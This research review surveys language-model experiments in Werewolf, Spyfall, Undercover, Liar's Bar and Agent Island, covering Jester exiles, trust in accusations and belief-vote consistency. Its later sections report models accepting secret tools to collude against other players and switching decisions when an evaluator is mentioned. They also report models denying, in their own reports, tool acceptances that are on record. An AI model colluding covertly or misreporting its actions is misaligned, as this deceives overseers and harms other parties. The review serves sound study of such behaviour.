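In ordinary Werewolf, a village can do well just by exiling whoever looks most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) makes this strategy dangerous by adding a Jester, who wins only by being exiled. If the Jester wins, the villagers and the werewolves both lose. The ten players are six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester, with no Seer. One model plays every seat, and each condition has ten games. In half of the conditions, the Jester also receives written lessons from its earlier games.

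| Model | Group exiled the Jester, without → with lessons | Werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day, without → with lessons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% → 60% | 70% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% → 70% | 30% → 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% → 60% | 30% → 40% |

The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. The abstract gives the Jester's share as 60–70%, but that range leaves out two of the six conditions. Each condition had only ten games, so the differences between models are very uncertain. The 95% interval around GPT-4.1's 70% is 40% to 89%.

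Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager to check whether GPT-4.1 was just bad at the game. The village won all 11 games. Villagers who exiled players at random would win only about 30% of games of this size without special roles, so GPT-4.1's werewolves must have been easy to spot. With the Jester present, the villagers won 35% of games, or 28% in a second table that appears to cover the same condition.

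Mittal concludes that the villagers follow suspicion without thinking about other players' goals. But a village could do equally badly while reasoning well. Suppose the villagers can always pick out the three suspicious players but cannot tell the Jester from the two werewolves. Ignoring night kills of the Jester, they win only if they exile both werewolves first, which has probability

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

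Another model read the public transcripts and guessed everyone's role. It identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, while guessing at random among the four roles would give 25%. If nothing in the conversation gave the Jester away, thinking harder about the Jester's goal would not have helped much.

The werewolves' votes are better evidence of poor reasoning. A werewolf knows its partner, so any other player who looks very suspicious may well be the Jester. Other players gave Jesters average suspicion scores of 0.65 to 0.81 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for villagers and Doctors. A werewolf also can't gain trust by joining the vote, because it loses as soon as the Jester is exiled. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves helped exile the Jester on the first day in 13 of 20 games.

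The werewolves voted for the Jester even though their prompt included a warning not to exile someone merely for looking suspicious, as that player might be the Jester. In the main games the Jester always had the same name, so Mittal ran about 30 more games per condition with GPT-4.1 and randomly assigned roles. Werewolves still voted for the Jester on the first day in 93% of the games with lessons, so the name was not the reason.

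Mittal also counts killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage, which is doubtful. The werewolves give up a chance to kill a villager, but they also remove a player whose exile would make them lose the game.

The effect of the lessons is much less certain. They seemed to hurt GPT-4.1's Jester in the main games, where its wins fell from seven to six, but in the games with random roles its win rate rose from 62.5% to 93.3%. The games with lessons are also not independent, because each Jester read the lessons from earlier games and a lucky early lesson could affect all the later ones.

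### What an accusation does to a belief

A werewolf who votes for the Jester may have misidentified the Jester, or may have identified the Jester correctly and still voted badly. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure what the model believes, most simply by asking it.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, collected 1,224 messages from 200 seven-player games in which one player suspected or accused another. Suppose Ben accuses Emma, and the model being tested is given the viewpoint of Farid, a villager. The model first reads everything Farid has witnessed so far and rates Ben and Emma from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then reads the accusation, along with its two ratings, and reports how far each belief has shifted, again from −3 to +3. Showing the model its earlier ratings focuses it on the new message but may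 also make it less likely to change them.

Yang and colleagues tested 29 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. All of them judged the same messages, so none had an easier game. Even before the accusation, the models rated werewolves as more suspicious than villagers, by 0.80 points for the smallest models and about 1.3 points for those above 10 billion parameters.

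After a direct accusation, suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a werewolf. When the model already trusted the accuser, the increases were almost the same, 0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for werewolves, though these figures also include milder suspicions. Whether the accusation was true also made little difference.

Yang and colleagues take this to mean that models accept a trusted player's accusation without considering that the player may be lying. But the observer doesn't know which team the accuser is on. A perfectly rational listener would believe two accusers equally if they seemed equally trustworthy and gave equally good reasons, so the mistake may have been to trust the werewolf in the first place.

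Accusations from players the model distrusts are a better test. If Farid thinks Ben is a werewolf, he should probably become less suspicious of Emma when Ben accuses her, because werewolves rarely accuse their partners. The table shows how the models' suspicion changed when the accuser really was a werewolf.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Accused, if the model trusted the accuser | Accused, if it distrusted the accuser | Accuser, if it distrusted the accuser |
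|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | +0.72 | +0.30 | −0.56 |
| 5–9 | +1.18 | +0.26 | −0.71 |
| 10–29 | +0.97 | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| 30 and above | +1.00 | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Six closed frontier models | +0.81 | −0.62 | +0.87 |

The smallest models moved toward the accusation even when they distrusted its source, and came to trust the source more. The frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did the opposite. But they still followed werewolves they trusted, so a werewolf who gains a strong model's trust can use that trust to get a villager exiled.

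Yang and colleagues did not control whom the models trusted, however. Trusted players may also argue better, so some of the difference between trusted and distrusted accusers could come from the accusations themselves. Giving the same accusation to a trusted player in one replay and a distrusted player in another would separate the effect of trust from the effect of the accusation.

### When a vote departs from a belief

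Knowing how strongly a model suspects one player is not enough to predict its vote. If Hugo thinks there is a 40% chance that Ana is a werewolf, he should vote for her when everyone else looks less suspicious, but not when he is fairly sure that Ben is a werewolf.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one underlying belief can explain a model's answers to different questions. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 situations from Game Arena's Werewolf transcripts. In three prompts, the models had to estimate how likely a certain player was to be a werewolf, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. In the other 13, they had to make a decision, such as whether to vote against that player if this were the last vote of the game.

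Most of the decision prompts came in sets that mean the same thing to someone who maximises expected points. For example, one prompt offers a bet that gains $r$ points if the player is a werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise. With a belief of $p$, accepting pays off when

$$rp-(1-p)\geq 0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\geq\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

With $r=4$, the model should accept if its probability estimate is at least 20%. Another prompt gives the 20% rule directly, and a third states that failing to vote out a werewolf is four times as bad as voting out a villager. A model whose stated probability is 30% should answer yes to all three.

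Smolin and Wilder assume that each situation gives the model a hidden degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1, and that its chance of answering yes to decision $j$ follows

$$\ln\frac{P_j(\text{yes})}{1-P_j(\text{yes})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

A stronger belief always makes yes more likely, but each prompt has its own tipping point, where the right-hand side is zero. They estimate these relationships from one set of situations. In new situations, they infer $z$ from the probability answers and use it to predict the decisions, or do the reverse. This would fail if models made up an unrelated answer to each prompt.

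For the most capable models, the predictions put two differing answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time across Werewolf and two other kinds of task, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability a strong model stated was almost as useful for prediction as all its other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and how strong a belief they needed before changing their choice depended on how the decision was worded. They often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form.

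A model asked the same question twice may reason its way to different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason several separate times about the same situation, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a researcher asks for a belief in one call and a vote in another, the two can differ because the model reasoned separately for each.

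These votes were hypothetical. In a real game, a player may vote with the majority to avoid suspicion, or for a second choice who is more likely to be exiled. The study therefore suggests that strong models act consistently on a belief when the decision is simple, but it doesn't show how often their votes in real games match what they believe. Researchers could measure this by asking models for a probability for every living player immediately before each vote.

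### Changing only the wording

If trust affects how a model judges an accusation, a player might earn that trust by speaking well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested this with a version of Werewolf that stores the content of every speech separately from its wording. For example, they could reword a speech that recommends a vote against somebody while keeping the recommendation and the reasons for it.

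Researchers played 30 seven-player games with a DeepSeek model in every seat and saved each game at the start of each day. They then replayed each day with one player's speeches rewritten, and repeated this for every living player. One set of replays used simpler or more elaborate English. In one example, the simple version accused a player of trying to "push the blame" onto someone, while the elaborate version used "divert suspicion". Another set made the speaker blunter or friendlier. Including the controls, there were 4,335 replays.

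The controls were essential because the model did not always act the same way twice. When Li and colleagues replayed a day without rewriting anything, 14% to 16% of votes changed. Without this comparison, they might have attributed these changes to wording.

Simple English changed votes 4.2 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did (95% interval 1.3 to 7.3), and elaborate English changed them 3.9 points more often (1.2 to 6.5). Neither result was significant after Li and colleagues corrected for making 15 comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance. Both kinds of English changed votes only about 2 points more often than the untouched controls did. Politeness had no clear effect on votes.

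Trust, which players rated from 1 to 10, did not change measurably either. The main measure could miss a small effect because it records how far ratings move but not in which direction. In the controls, ratings moved by 0.62 points on average. If those movements follow a bell curve, lowering every rating by another 0.2 points would raise the average movement by only about 0.02, which is within the reported margin of error. In a separate analysis that accounted for direction, friendly wording lowered village players' trust in the speaker by 0.08 points, but Li and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. A large effect on trust is still very unlikely in these games.

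Every player in Li and colleagues' games was the same model, so all the speeches may still have sounded alike. Their result therefore doesn't show that models would ignore the difference between a copy's style and another model's. Wording may matter more between different models, as it perhaps did when Gemini's villagers faced GPT-4 in Werewolf Arena.

### From one change to a general claim

A high win rate in a tournament can have many causes. Fauchard and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only one player's goal, so they can attribute a large fall in wins to that change. Replaying a saved day allows an even closer comparison, because both versions start with the same players, roles and history.

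But a cause found in one model may have a different effect in another. Open models with at least 30 billion parameters became 0.66 points more suspicious of a player whom a werewolf directly accused, while the frontier models became 0.13 points less suspicious. Testing only the open models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the frontier models. The models in the Jester games date from 2024 and 2025, so their self-defeating votes are also weak evidence about current frontier models.

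The exact wording of the prompt also matters. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models changed their decisions when the same choice was worded differently. Fauchard and colleagues apparently described each disloyal goal in only one way, and a different description might make a player sabotage its team more openly or hardly at all. Testing several descriptions of each goal would show how much of the effect comes from the goal rather than its wording.

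None of these experiments varied whether two players were copies of the same model, which is the comparison needed to test for collusion between players on opposing teams. Li and colleagues' method could be adapted to make this comparison. Ana, a werewolf, would make the same argument in every replay, worded sometimes by the model that plays Emma and sometimes by another model. If Emma voted to eliminate Ana less often when the wording came from Emma's own model, and other models playing Emma showed no such difference, the likely cause would be that Emma's model recognized its own style.

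## Spyfall and Undercover, where allies must find each other by clues

A non-spy in Spyfall has to show his allies that he knows the secret location while the spy listens. Suppose the location is a submarine. "Everyone there follows orders" is true of perhaps ten of the thirty locations on the list, including the military base, the pirate ship and the police station. "You can't open a window, and you may stay for months" fits little besides the submarine and the space station. The second clue is better evidence that the speaker knows the location, but it also helps the spy far more.

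### What a clue gives away

If a clue fits $k$ of the 30 places, a spy who has heard nothing else has to pick one of those $k$, so he guesses right with probability $1/k$.

Emma, who is not the spy, hears the same clue. A non-spy's clue always fits the secret place. A spy who picks a place at random and describes it will fit the real one with probability $k/30$. A fitting clue therefore favours innocence by $30/k$ to 1. With five players, three of the four others are innocent, so Emma starts at odds of 3 to 1 that the speaker is innocent. The clue moves her to

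$$3\times\frac{30}{k}=\frac{90}{k}\ \text{to}\ 1,\qquad\text{a confidence of}\quad\frac{90}{90+k}.$$

| Places the clue fits ($k$) | Spy's chance of guessing right | Emma's confidence in the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 99% |

A fairly vague clue works better than a precise one. A clue that narrows 30 places to 10 raises Emma's confidence by 15 points and the spy's chance of guessing the place by less than 7. Narrowing them further to 2 adds only 8 points to her confidence but raises the spy's chance by another 40.

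This calculation assumes that all places are equally likely, that play stops after one clue, that the spy speaks blindly, and that everyone agrees on which places a clue fits. The last three assumptions fail in important ways in real games.

Each clue tells Emma about one speaker, but the spy can combine all the clues, so players who are each careful can still together reveal the place. Suppose four non-spies each give a clue that fits the real place and nine of the 29 others, chosen at random. A wrong place fits all four clues with probability $(9/29)^4$, which is under 1%, and a spy who picks among the places that fit is right about 88% of the time.

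The spy can also use earlier players' clues. If the first clue leaves ten possible places and the spy then says something true of all ten, his clue is certain to fit, and Emma's confidence in him stays at 75%.

Finally, allies may understand a clue better than the spy does. If a remark narrows the location to two places for someone who knows the city but ten for a stranger, Emma's confidence reaches 98% while the spy's chance of guessing the right one stays at 10%. Copies of one model might have this advantage without trying, because they associate the same things with a place. Most experiments with these games use copies of one model for all the non-spy players.

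### The first experiments, from 2023

*GameEval* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested three OpenAI models at a game it called SpyFall, though the rules are those of Undercover. One model played the spy and another played all five villagers, with 11 word pairs and 30 completed games per pair. The spy wins by surviving until only two players are left, and would win a third of the time if the group exiled players at random.

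| Model playing the spy | Wins against text-davinci-003 | Wins against ChatGPT | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | – | 37% | 14% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 51% | – | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 48% | – |

GPT-4's villages caught spies far more often than expected by chance. Villages of text-davinci-003, an older model, did worse than random exile against both opponents. One model gave all the villagers' clues and cast all their votes, so the win rates can't show whether poor clues or poor votes caused the losses.

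SpyGame, the four-player framework in *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models*, always uses three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo as villagers and the model under test as the spy. GPT-4 won 33% of its games, GPT-3.5 Turbo 21%, and two older models 16% and 18%. Exiling players at random would let the spy win half the time, so the clues did help the villagers. GPT-4 won more often than the GPT-3.5 Turbo spy, which shared the villagers' style, so an unfamiliar style can't have been a decisive handicap here.

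The SpyGame researchers also checked whether anything besides the clues affected the models' votes. They had every player say only a row of dots, which left no evidence to vote on. The first speaker still received 32% of the votes and the last 20%. Given a list of three suspects, the models chose the first 43% of the time, the second 7% and the third 50%. They also voted more often for some names than others. For the main experiments, the researchers shuffled the speaking order and the lists, and called the players "Player 1" to "Player 4" because those names had produced the smallest differences in votes. Shuffling spreads the position biases evenly across players but doesn't remove them. A single vote may still depend on a suspect's position on a list, so it is poor evidence of how a model interpreted the clues.

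The same researchers tested clue-giving on its own by asking models to describe 40 words so vaguely that nobody could guess them. Judges rated from 1 to 5 how well each description fitted the word and some similar words. Two human judges gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of 2.85 for the right word and 2.83 for the similar ones. Clues this vague hide the word almost completely, but they also give an ally no evidence that the speaker is on the same side.

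GPT-4 also served as a judge. It rated the fit to the right word much higher than the two human judges did for clues by GPT-4 (4.38 against 2.85) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (4.76 against 3.46), but almost the same for clues by Vicuna, an open model from outside OpenAI (3.81 against 3.83). One would expect this if related models understood each other's clues better than outsiders do. The evidence is weak, though, because the human judges disagreed widely with each other, and GPT-4 was given the right word and did not have to guess it.

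### Players who don't know which side they are on

In Undercover, players have to work out which side they are on before they can help it. Just before the first vote, the SpyGame researchers asked the spy to name the one spy among the four players. The models named themselves 14% to 23% of the time, no better than the 25% expected from random guessing. They identified the other three players correctly 72% to 77% of the time, but a score like this was almost guaranteed because all three were villagers, and a spy who wrongly accused one of them still got the other two right.

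Wei, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games*, saw the same difficulty with GLM-4 9B, a small open model. Spies who had worked out their role often changed their minds in later rounds, and civilians sometimes took themselves for spies. A civilian who makes this mistake will hide from his allies and vote against them, so he can do as much damage as a disloyal player while trying to play well. Knowing one's role isn't always enough either, since one trained model fails at Chameleon, a related clue game in which the odd player out knows his role.

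*LLMArena* (2024) gives an example of a simpler mistake. A model whose word was "moon" heard another player, whose word was "sun", describe it as "big and hot". The model thought this player might be giving an unrelated answer to confuse people, and it suspected two others whose clues had been unremarkable or merely specific.

In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), a GPT model wrote itself a strategy for Undercover that recommends broad, ambiguous descriptions whichever side the player is on. This is reasonable advice for one player, but if everybody follows it, every clue fits both words and the group is back to voting at random.

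### Secrets that not every model knows

Multicultural Spyfall changes how much the players know about the secret. Wibowo and colleagues ran 9,000 games between six models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, two Qwen3 models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The secret was either a generic place, in English, Indonesian, Chinese or Egyptian Arabic, or a local place or food, in one of the last three languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 70% of its games, and Llama won 18%. All six are now well behind the strongest models.

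The table shows how often spies who guessed named the right secret. A blind guess would be right 3% of the time.

| Secret | English | Indonesian | Chinese | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic places | 67.3% | 67.1% | 64.2% | 59.5% |
| Local places | – | 49.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Local foods | – | 40.9% | 51.6% | 24.4% |

Non-spies can win with a local secret by mistakenly giving wrong clues about it, rather than by hiding it more skilfully. When the secret was Loloh Cemcem, a traditional Indonesian drink, some of the weaker non-spies did not recognise the name and answered as if it were fried food. Their answers misinformed the other non-spies, but also led spies to guess martabak, a pancake-like street food, so the non-spies won.

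When models know less about the possible secrets, a model wins less often as the spy but gains as the non-spies, because the opposing spy guesses wrong more often. In Egyptian Arabic, Gemini 2.5 Pro as the spy won by guessing the secret in 49% of games with generic places and 25% of games with foods. When it played the non-spies, it won through a spy's wrong guess in 34% of games with places and 60% with foods. Ratings based on wins therefore barely change when the secrets become harder for everyone, and they can't measure how well the allies communicated.

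Most games ended before the allies had much chance to find each other. The spy ended 69% of all games by guessing, usually on the sixth turn, the first on which guessing is allowed. Nearly half of these guesses were wrong, although the prompt told spies to wait if they were unsure. Votes ended only 12% of games. Unreadable output ended the other 19%, and Llama caused 71% of those failures.

When they did vote, the two Gemini models named the spy about 70% of the time. Gemma, Llama and the smaller Qwen model scored below the 25% expected from random voting. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always voted alike. Gemma's copies also tended to agree, with votes on average less divided than a three-to-one split, but they were usually wrong. Agreement among four copies is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent voters, because the same habit of reasoning can mislead all the copies.

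Wibowo and colleagues read 20 games in which the group had voted out a Gemini spy. The spy was most often caught for giving a vague answer after the others had given specific ones. In one game the secret was Binus, an Indonesian private university famous for its fees. When asked about the cost, the spy said it depended on one's perspective. That answer would fit almost any place, but a player who knew the secret was unlikely to give it. Other spies asked about things the conversation had already made obvious, such as who mainly used the place when it was clearly a university.

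#### Leaks and broken rules

Some models gave away the secret when playing as non-spies. Llama did so in 17% of its non-spy games in English, 30% in Chinese and 37% in Indonesian. Gemma and the smaller Qwen model never did it in English, but did in 5% and 9% of their Chinese games, respectively. Neither Gemini model ever leaked the secret. The Qwen models were trained on a great deal of Chinese text, so poor command of the language is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A leak didn't always help the spy. When one player let slip "Bika Ambon", an Indonesian cake, the spy guessed a different cake.

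The spy was always a different model from the non-spies, so these leaks were blunders, not attempts by a model to help a copy of itself.

The Arabic games also happened to test whether players can identify a spy by its writing style. The instructions required Egyptian Arabic, but only the Gemini models mostly complied. The other four mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, so a Gemini spy among four copies of Qwen or Gemma should have been easy to pick out. Yet with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the spy, the non-spies voted out an innocent player in 9.8% of Arabic games, compared with 6.0% in Chinese and 3.8% in Indonesian. These fairly weak models, at least, don't seem to have made good use of the difference in dialect.

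### Undercover-V, where lying is against the rules

In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether players do better if they work out everyone's role before they act. Their version of Undercover has five citizens and one spy. Every description must be true of the speaker's own word, so the spy can be vague but cannot lie.

The study compared three kinds of agent. The simplest describes its word and votes directly from the conversation. The second first infers which side each player is on, including itself. The most elaborate does this too, but it also keeps a running guess at the other word and uses a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to test whether the other players' descriptions are compatible with its own word. Each kind played 30 games against each of the others with each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Medium and Mixtral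 8x22B.

As spies, the three kinds of agent won 9.6%, 13.8% and 17.1% of their games on average. Quan and colleagues describe the last figure as a 78% improvement on the first. If each average covers all the relevant games, there were 240 per kind, and the percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins. The gap between 33 and 41 could easily be luck. The gap between 23 and 41 probably isn't, but the comparison favors the most elaborate agent, because its spies never faced citizens of their own kind. Those citizens were the best at spotting spies, and the simplest spies faced them in half their games.

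All three kinds of spy won less than a third of their games, the share they would win if players were exiled at random, so the citizens were learning something from the clues. To find out what the agents had inferred, Quan and colleagues devised an "attributional score". It is a description's similarity to a definition of the citizens' word, divided by its similarity to a definition of the spy's word and multiplied by its average similarity to the other players' descriptions. With GPT-4o as the spy, the score rose from 0.60 for the simplest agent to 0.78 for the most elaborate.

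The score is a useful measure of how much a spy sounds like the citizens, but it doesn't show that the spy inferred their intentions. If the words are "apple" and "banana", a player who says "people eat it" blends in even if he has inferred nothing about the others. Asking each agent which word it believed the others had, and comparing the answer with the actual word, would test the inference more directly. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their game reduces intention to which of two similar words a player holds.

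### More than one spy

With a single spy, these games mainly test cooperation among strangers. A second spy makes a conspiracy possible. SpyGame's rules allow several spies, but its experiments use only one.

In *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) put four civilians and two spies in each game of Undercover and told nobody which side they were on. The spies win once they equal the civilians in number. The civilians won about two thirds of the games, compared with the one third they would win if players were exiled at random. The two spies had to work out that they were spies and then find each other, while ordinary clues were already exposing them. The prompts also deliberately limited the players' strategies, because the researchers wanted to test whether models understand concepts, so the result is weak evidence of what two determined spies could do.

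In an earlier paper, *Who is Undercover?*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to help the spies find each other. They had GPT-3.5 play games with three civilians and two spies, and added prompts that told players to reflect on their own side and look for teammates. The rate at which spies correctly trusted each other rose from 33% to 67%, and their share of wins rose from 25% to 60%.

The spies win under these rules once a single civilian is left, so they would win 70% of games if players were exiled at random. This makes the result weaker evidence of a hidden team forming than it appears. The civilians apparently received the same prompts, and they became worse at recognising both allies and opponents, so much of the spies' gain may have come from confused civilians. Dong and colleagues don't report how many games they ran, so the size of the gain is also uncertain.

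They also describe a spy who gained the civilians' trust by voting against the other spy, who was more exposed. A werewolf who did this would be knowingly sacrificing a partner. In Undercover, a spy can at most suspect who his partner is, and he might cast the same vote while still thinking he is a civilian. Only the voter's private reasoning could help distinguish a deliberate sacrifice from that mistake.

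There seems to be no published test of Spyfall or Undercover with language-model spies who know each other. Researchers could run a simple one by playing the same deals twice and telling the two spies about each other only the second time. The difference in wins would measure how much this knowledge helps them. In Spyfall, it should help even before a vote, because two spies who don't know about each other may each mistake the other's bluff for a real clue and narrow the list of possible locations to the wrong ones.

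None of these experiments tests for collusion between players on opposing teams. Spyfall would be a good test, because a non-spy running the same model as the spy could help the spy by leaking the secret or through its votes. Leaks would be an especially clear sign of collusion in models like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which never leaked the secret to a spy running another model.

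## Alliances that players choose for themselves

The rules of Werewolf, Spyfall and Undercover assign every player to a side, but Liar's Bar has no sides, so a player who helps another does so by choice. Players also choose their own allies in Agent Island and Cooperate to Compete, where they make private promises that no rule enforces. These three games can show whether models form alliances when they don't have to, whom they pick, and when they betray each other.

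### An offer of a secret partner

Each player starts a round of Liar's Bar with two cards that match the target card, two that don't, and a joker that counts as a match. Players take turns laying one to three cards and claiming that they match, and only the next player may challenge the claim. A player who is caught bluffing or who challenges an honest claim pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. The chance that it fires is 1/6 on a player's first pull and rises with each pull the player survives.

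Zeng and Rudzicz add two secret tools to this game. The harness offers one player a tool, describes it as unfair to the others, and lets the player accept or refuse. A player who accepts then chooses a partner, who is invited separately, and the tool works only if the partner also accepts. One tool is a private message channel. The other is a hint, shown only to the two allies, with instructions to let each other's claims pass, even when they suspect a bluff, and to challenge the other players instead.

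Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. The four smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accepted all 4,000 offers they received.

Many acceptances produced no alliance because the models kept inviting a player that always refused. GPT-4.1 picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 97% of the hints it accepted, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 95%. Claude refused every invitation too, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's produced an alliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked GPT-4.1 for 99% of its hints, and nearly all of its attempted alliances formed.

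If each model kept one name throughout, GPT-4.1 may have chosen allies by name rather than by judging which model would make the best ally. The players were called Mike, Luke, Lily and Quinn, and names also made a difference in Undercover and Mini-Mafia. The most useful ally is the next player, but the models can't have chosen by seat because the offer left out the seating order.

### What acceptance and refusal depend on

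Zeng and Rudzicz also offered the same tools under other descriptions. The neutral description still presented the tool as private and exclusive, but left out the word "unfair" and any mention of fighting or eliminating the other players. They later offered the tools to four newer models under the unfair and neutral descriptions. The table gives the acceptance rate for the channel, then for the hint.

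| Model | Described as unfair | Described neutrally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% / 68% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Every model that refused the tool when it was labelled unfair accepted it about half the time or more when the description was neutral. This supports Zeng and Rudzicz's conclusion that refusing a tool labelled unfair does not show that a model would refuse the same tool without the label. As they point out, anyone trying to get models to collude would leave the label out.

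Accepting the neutral offer is less clearly a mistake. Collusion depends on what the other players expect, and a model can infer some of that from the word "unfair". Without that word, the model has to work out for itself that the other two players are counting on independent play, and many games allow private talks.

Zeng and Rudzicz offered models an analysis tool and a guidance tool that all players could use on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted both every time, so it seemed to distinguish fair help from unfair help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both every time. It cited fairness in its written explanations for refusing the secret tools, but since it also refused the fair ones, it may simply prefer to play without help.

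Zeng and Rudzicz then described the fair tools neutrally too. Claude never accepted the analysis tool and accepted the guidance tool 37% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted neither. Because both models accepted the secret tools more often than this, Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the models weren't just accepting anything described neutrally. That seems right, but Qwen's acceptance of fair tools fell from 100% to 0% when the description changed, so its sensitivity to wording isn't specific to collusion.

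Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects:

- When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14% and DeepSeek-R1's to 24%. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, and none of the open models changed.
- The original offer presents the tool as the game designer's choice, which could make it look like part of the game. Without that, most models still accepted, but GPT-4.1 took the channel only 52% of the time and the smallest Qwen model never did.
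- When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to between 0% and 16% in all eight larger models. Three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

Mentioning an observer also affected decisions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every neutral offer when the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even when told that the evaluator could not see the decision.

Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 reports about secret tools, a model denied an acceptance that was on record, and in 65 of those cases it had kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see only the model's report. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting secret tools every time under that condition, but it also usually denied accepting fair ones, so it wasn't hiding only unfair tools. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes denied accepting secret tools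 but never fair ones. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting a tool. Researchers who want to know whether players have a secret alliance should therefore check the harness's log before asking the players.

### What the alliances did to the scores

Zeng and Rudzicz measured actual play only with the four smallest models. They ran sequences of 50 games, introduced the tools at game 20, and compared the results with sequences without tools. With the private channel, the two allies' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, while their bluffing rose only from 43.9% to 51.4%. Their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game, and the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06.

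The allies used the channel to cooperate. Of 1,869 secret messages from 31 games, 80% shared the sender's cards, 74% discussed whom to target, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge. With the hint, such promises would be weaker evidence that the models chose to cooperate, because the allies would be told to spare each other and might just be following that instruction.

The scores also went up partly for a reason that needs no alliance. A player gets 2 points for challenging a bluff and 2 for letting an honest claim pass, and loses 1 for challenging an honest claim and surviving the trigger pull. If $b$ is the chance that a claim is a bluff, the expected points are roughly

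$$\text{pass: } 2(1-b),\qquad\text{challenge: } 2b-(1-b)=3b-1.$$

Passing is better than challenging whenever $b$ is below 60%. If everyone bluffs about 44% of the time, as the future allies did without the channel, passing earns 1.12 points on average and challenging earns 0.32. The revolver makes challenging look even worse, since a challenger would be wrong more often than right. These small models played poorly by challenging nearly everything, so anything that made them challenge less would probably have raised their scores.

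The seating is another reason to doubt that the pact explains the whole change. While all four players are still in, at most one of the two allies sits directly after the other, so at most about half of the claims they can challenge come from a partner. If they had spared only each other, their combined challenge rate should have stayed near 50%. The rate fell further, so either they also challenged the other players less, or they were often the last two left. A useful comparison would be to openly advise the two players to challenge less, without giving them a partner, and measure how much of the gain remains.

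Cleanup, the other game in the study, had the opposite result from Liar's Bar, where the allies gained a lot and the others lost little. Players in Cleanup collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps. When two players had the secret channel, the other two's average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32, but the allies' average also fell, from 6.79 to 5.87. With the hint, the outsiders fell from 6.19 to 0.06 and the allies barely changed. The payoff definition of collusion requires every colluder to gain, and these averages don't show that. Zeng and Rudzicz rely instead on the allies' running totals, which rose above those in games without tools.

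Both results come from models far weaker than those in the table of newer models. GPT-5.5 might use a private channel better, or it might play so well without the channel that an ally adds little.

### Promises that nothing enforces

In Agent Island, which Murphy (2026) modelled on the television show *Survivor*, players have to find allies themselves, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz's alliances start with an offer from the harness. Seven different models play under random-letter labels. In each of five rounds, every remaining player picks another for a private talk, everyone makes a public pitch, and then all vote in secret to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players choose the winner from the last two, so a player who betrays an ally may need that ally's vote later.

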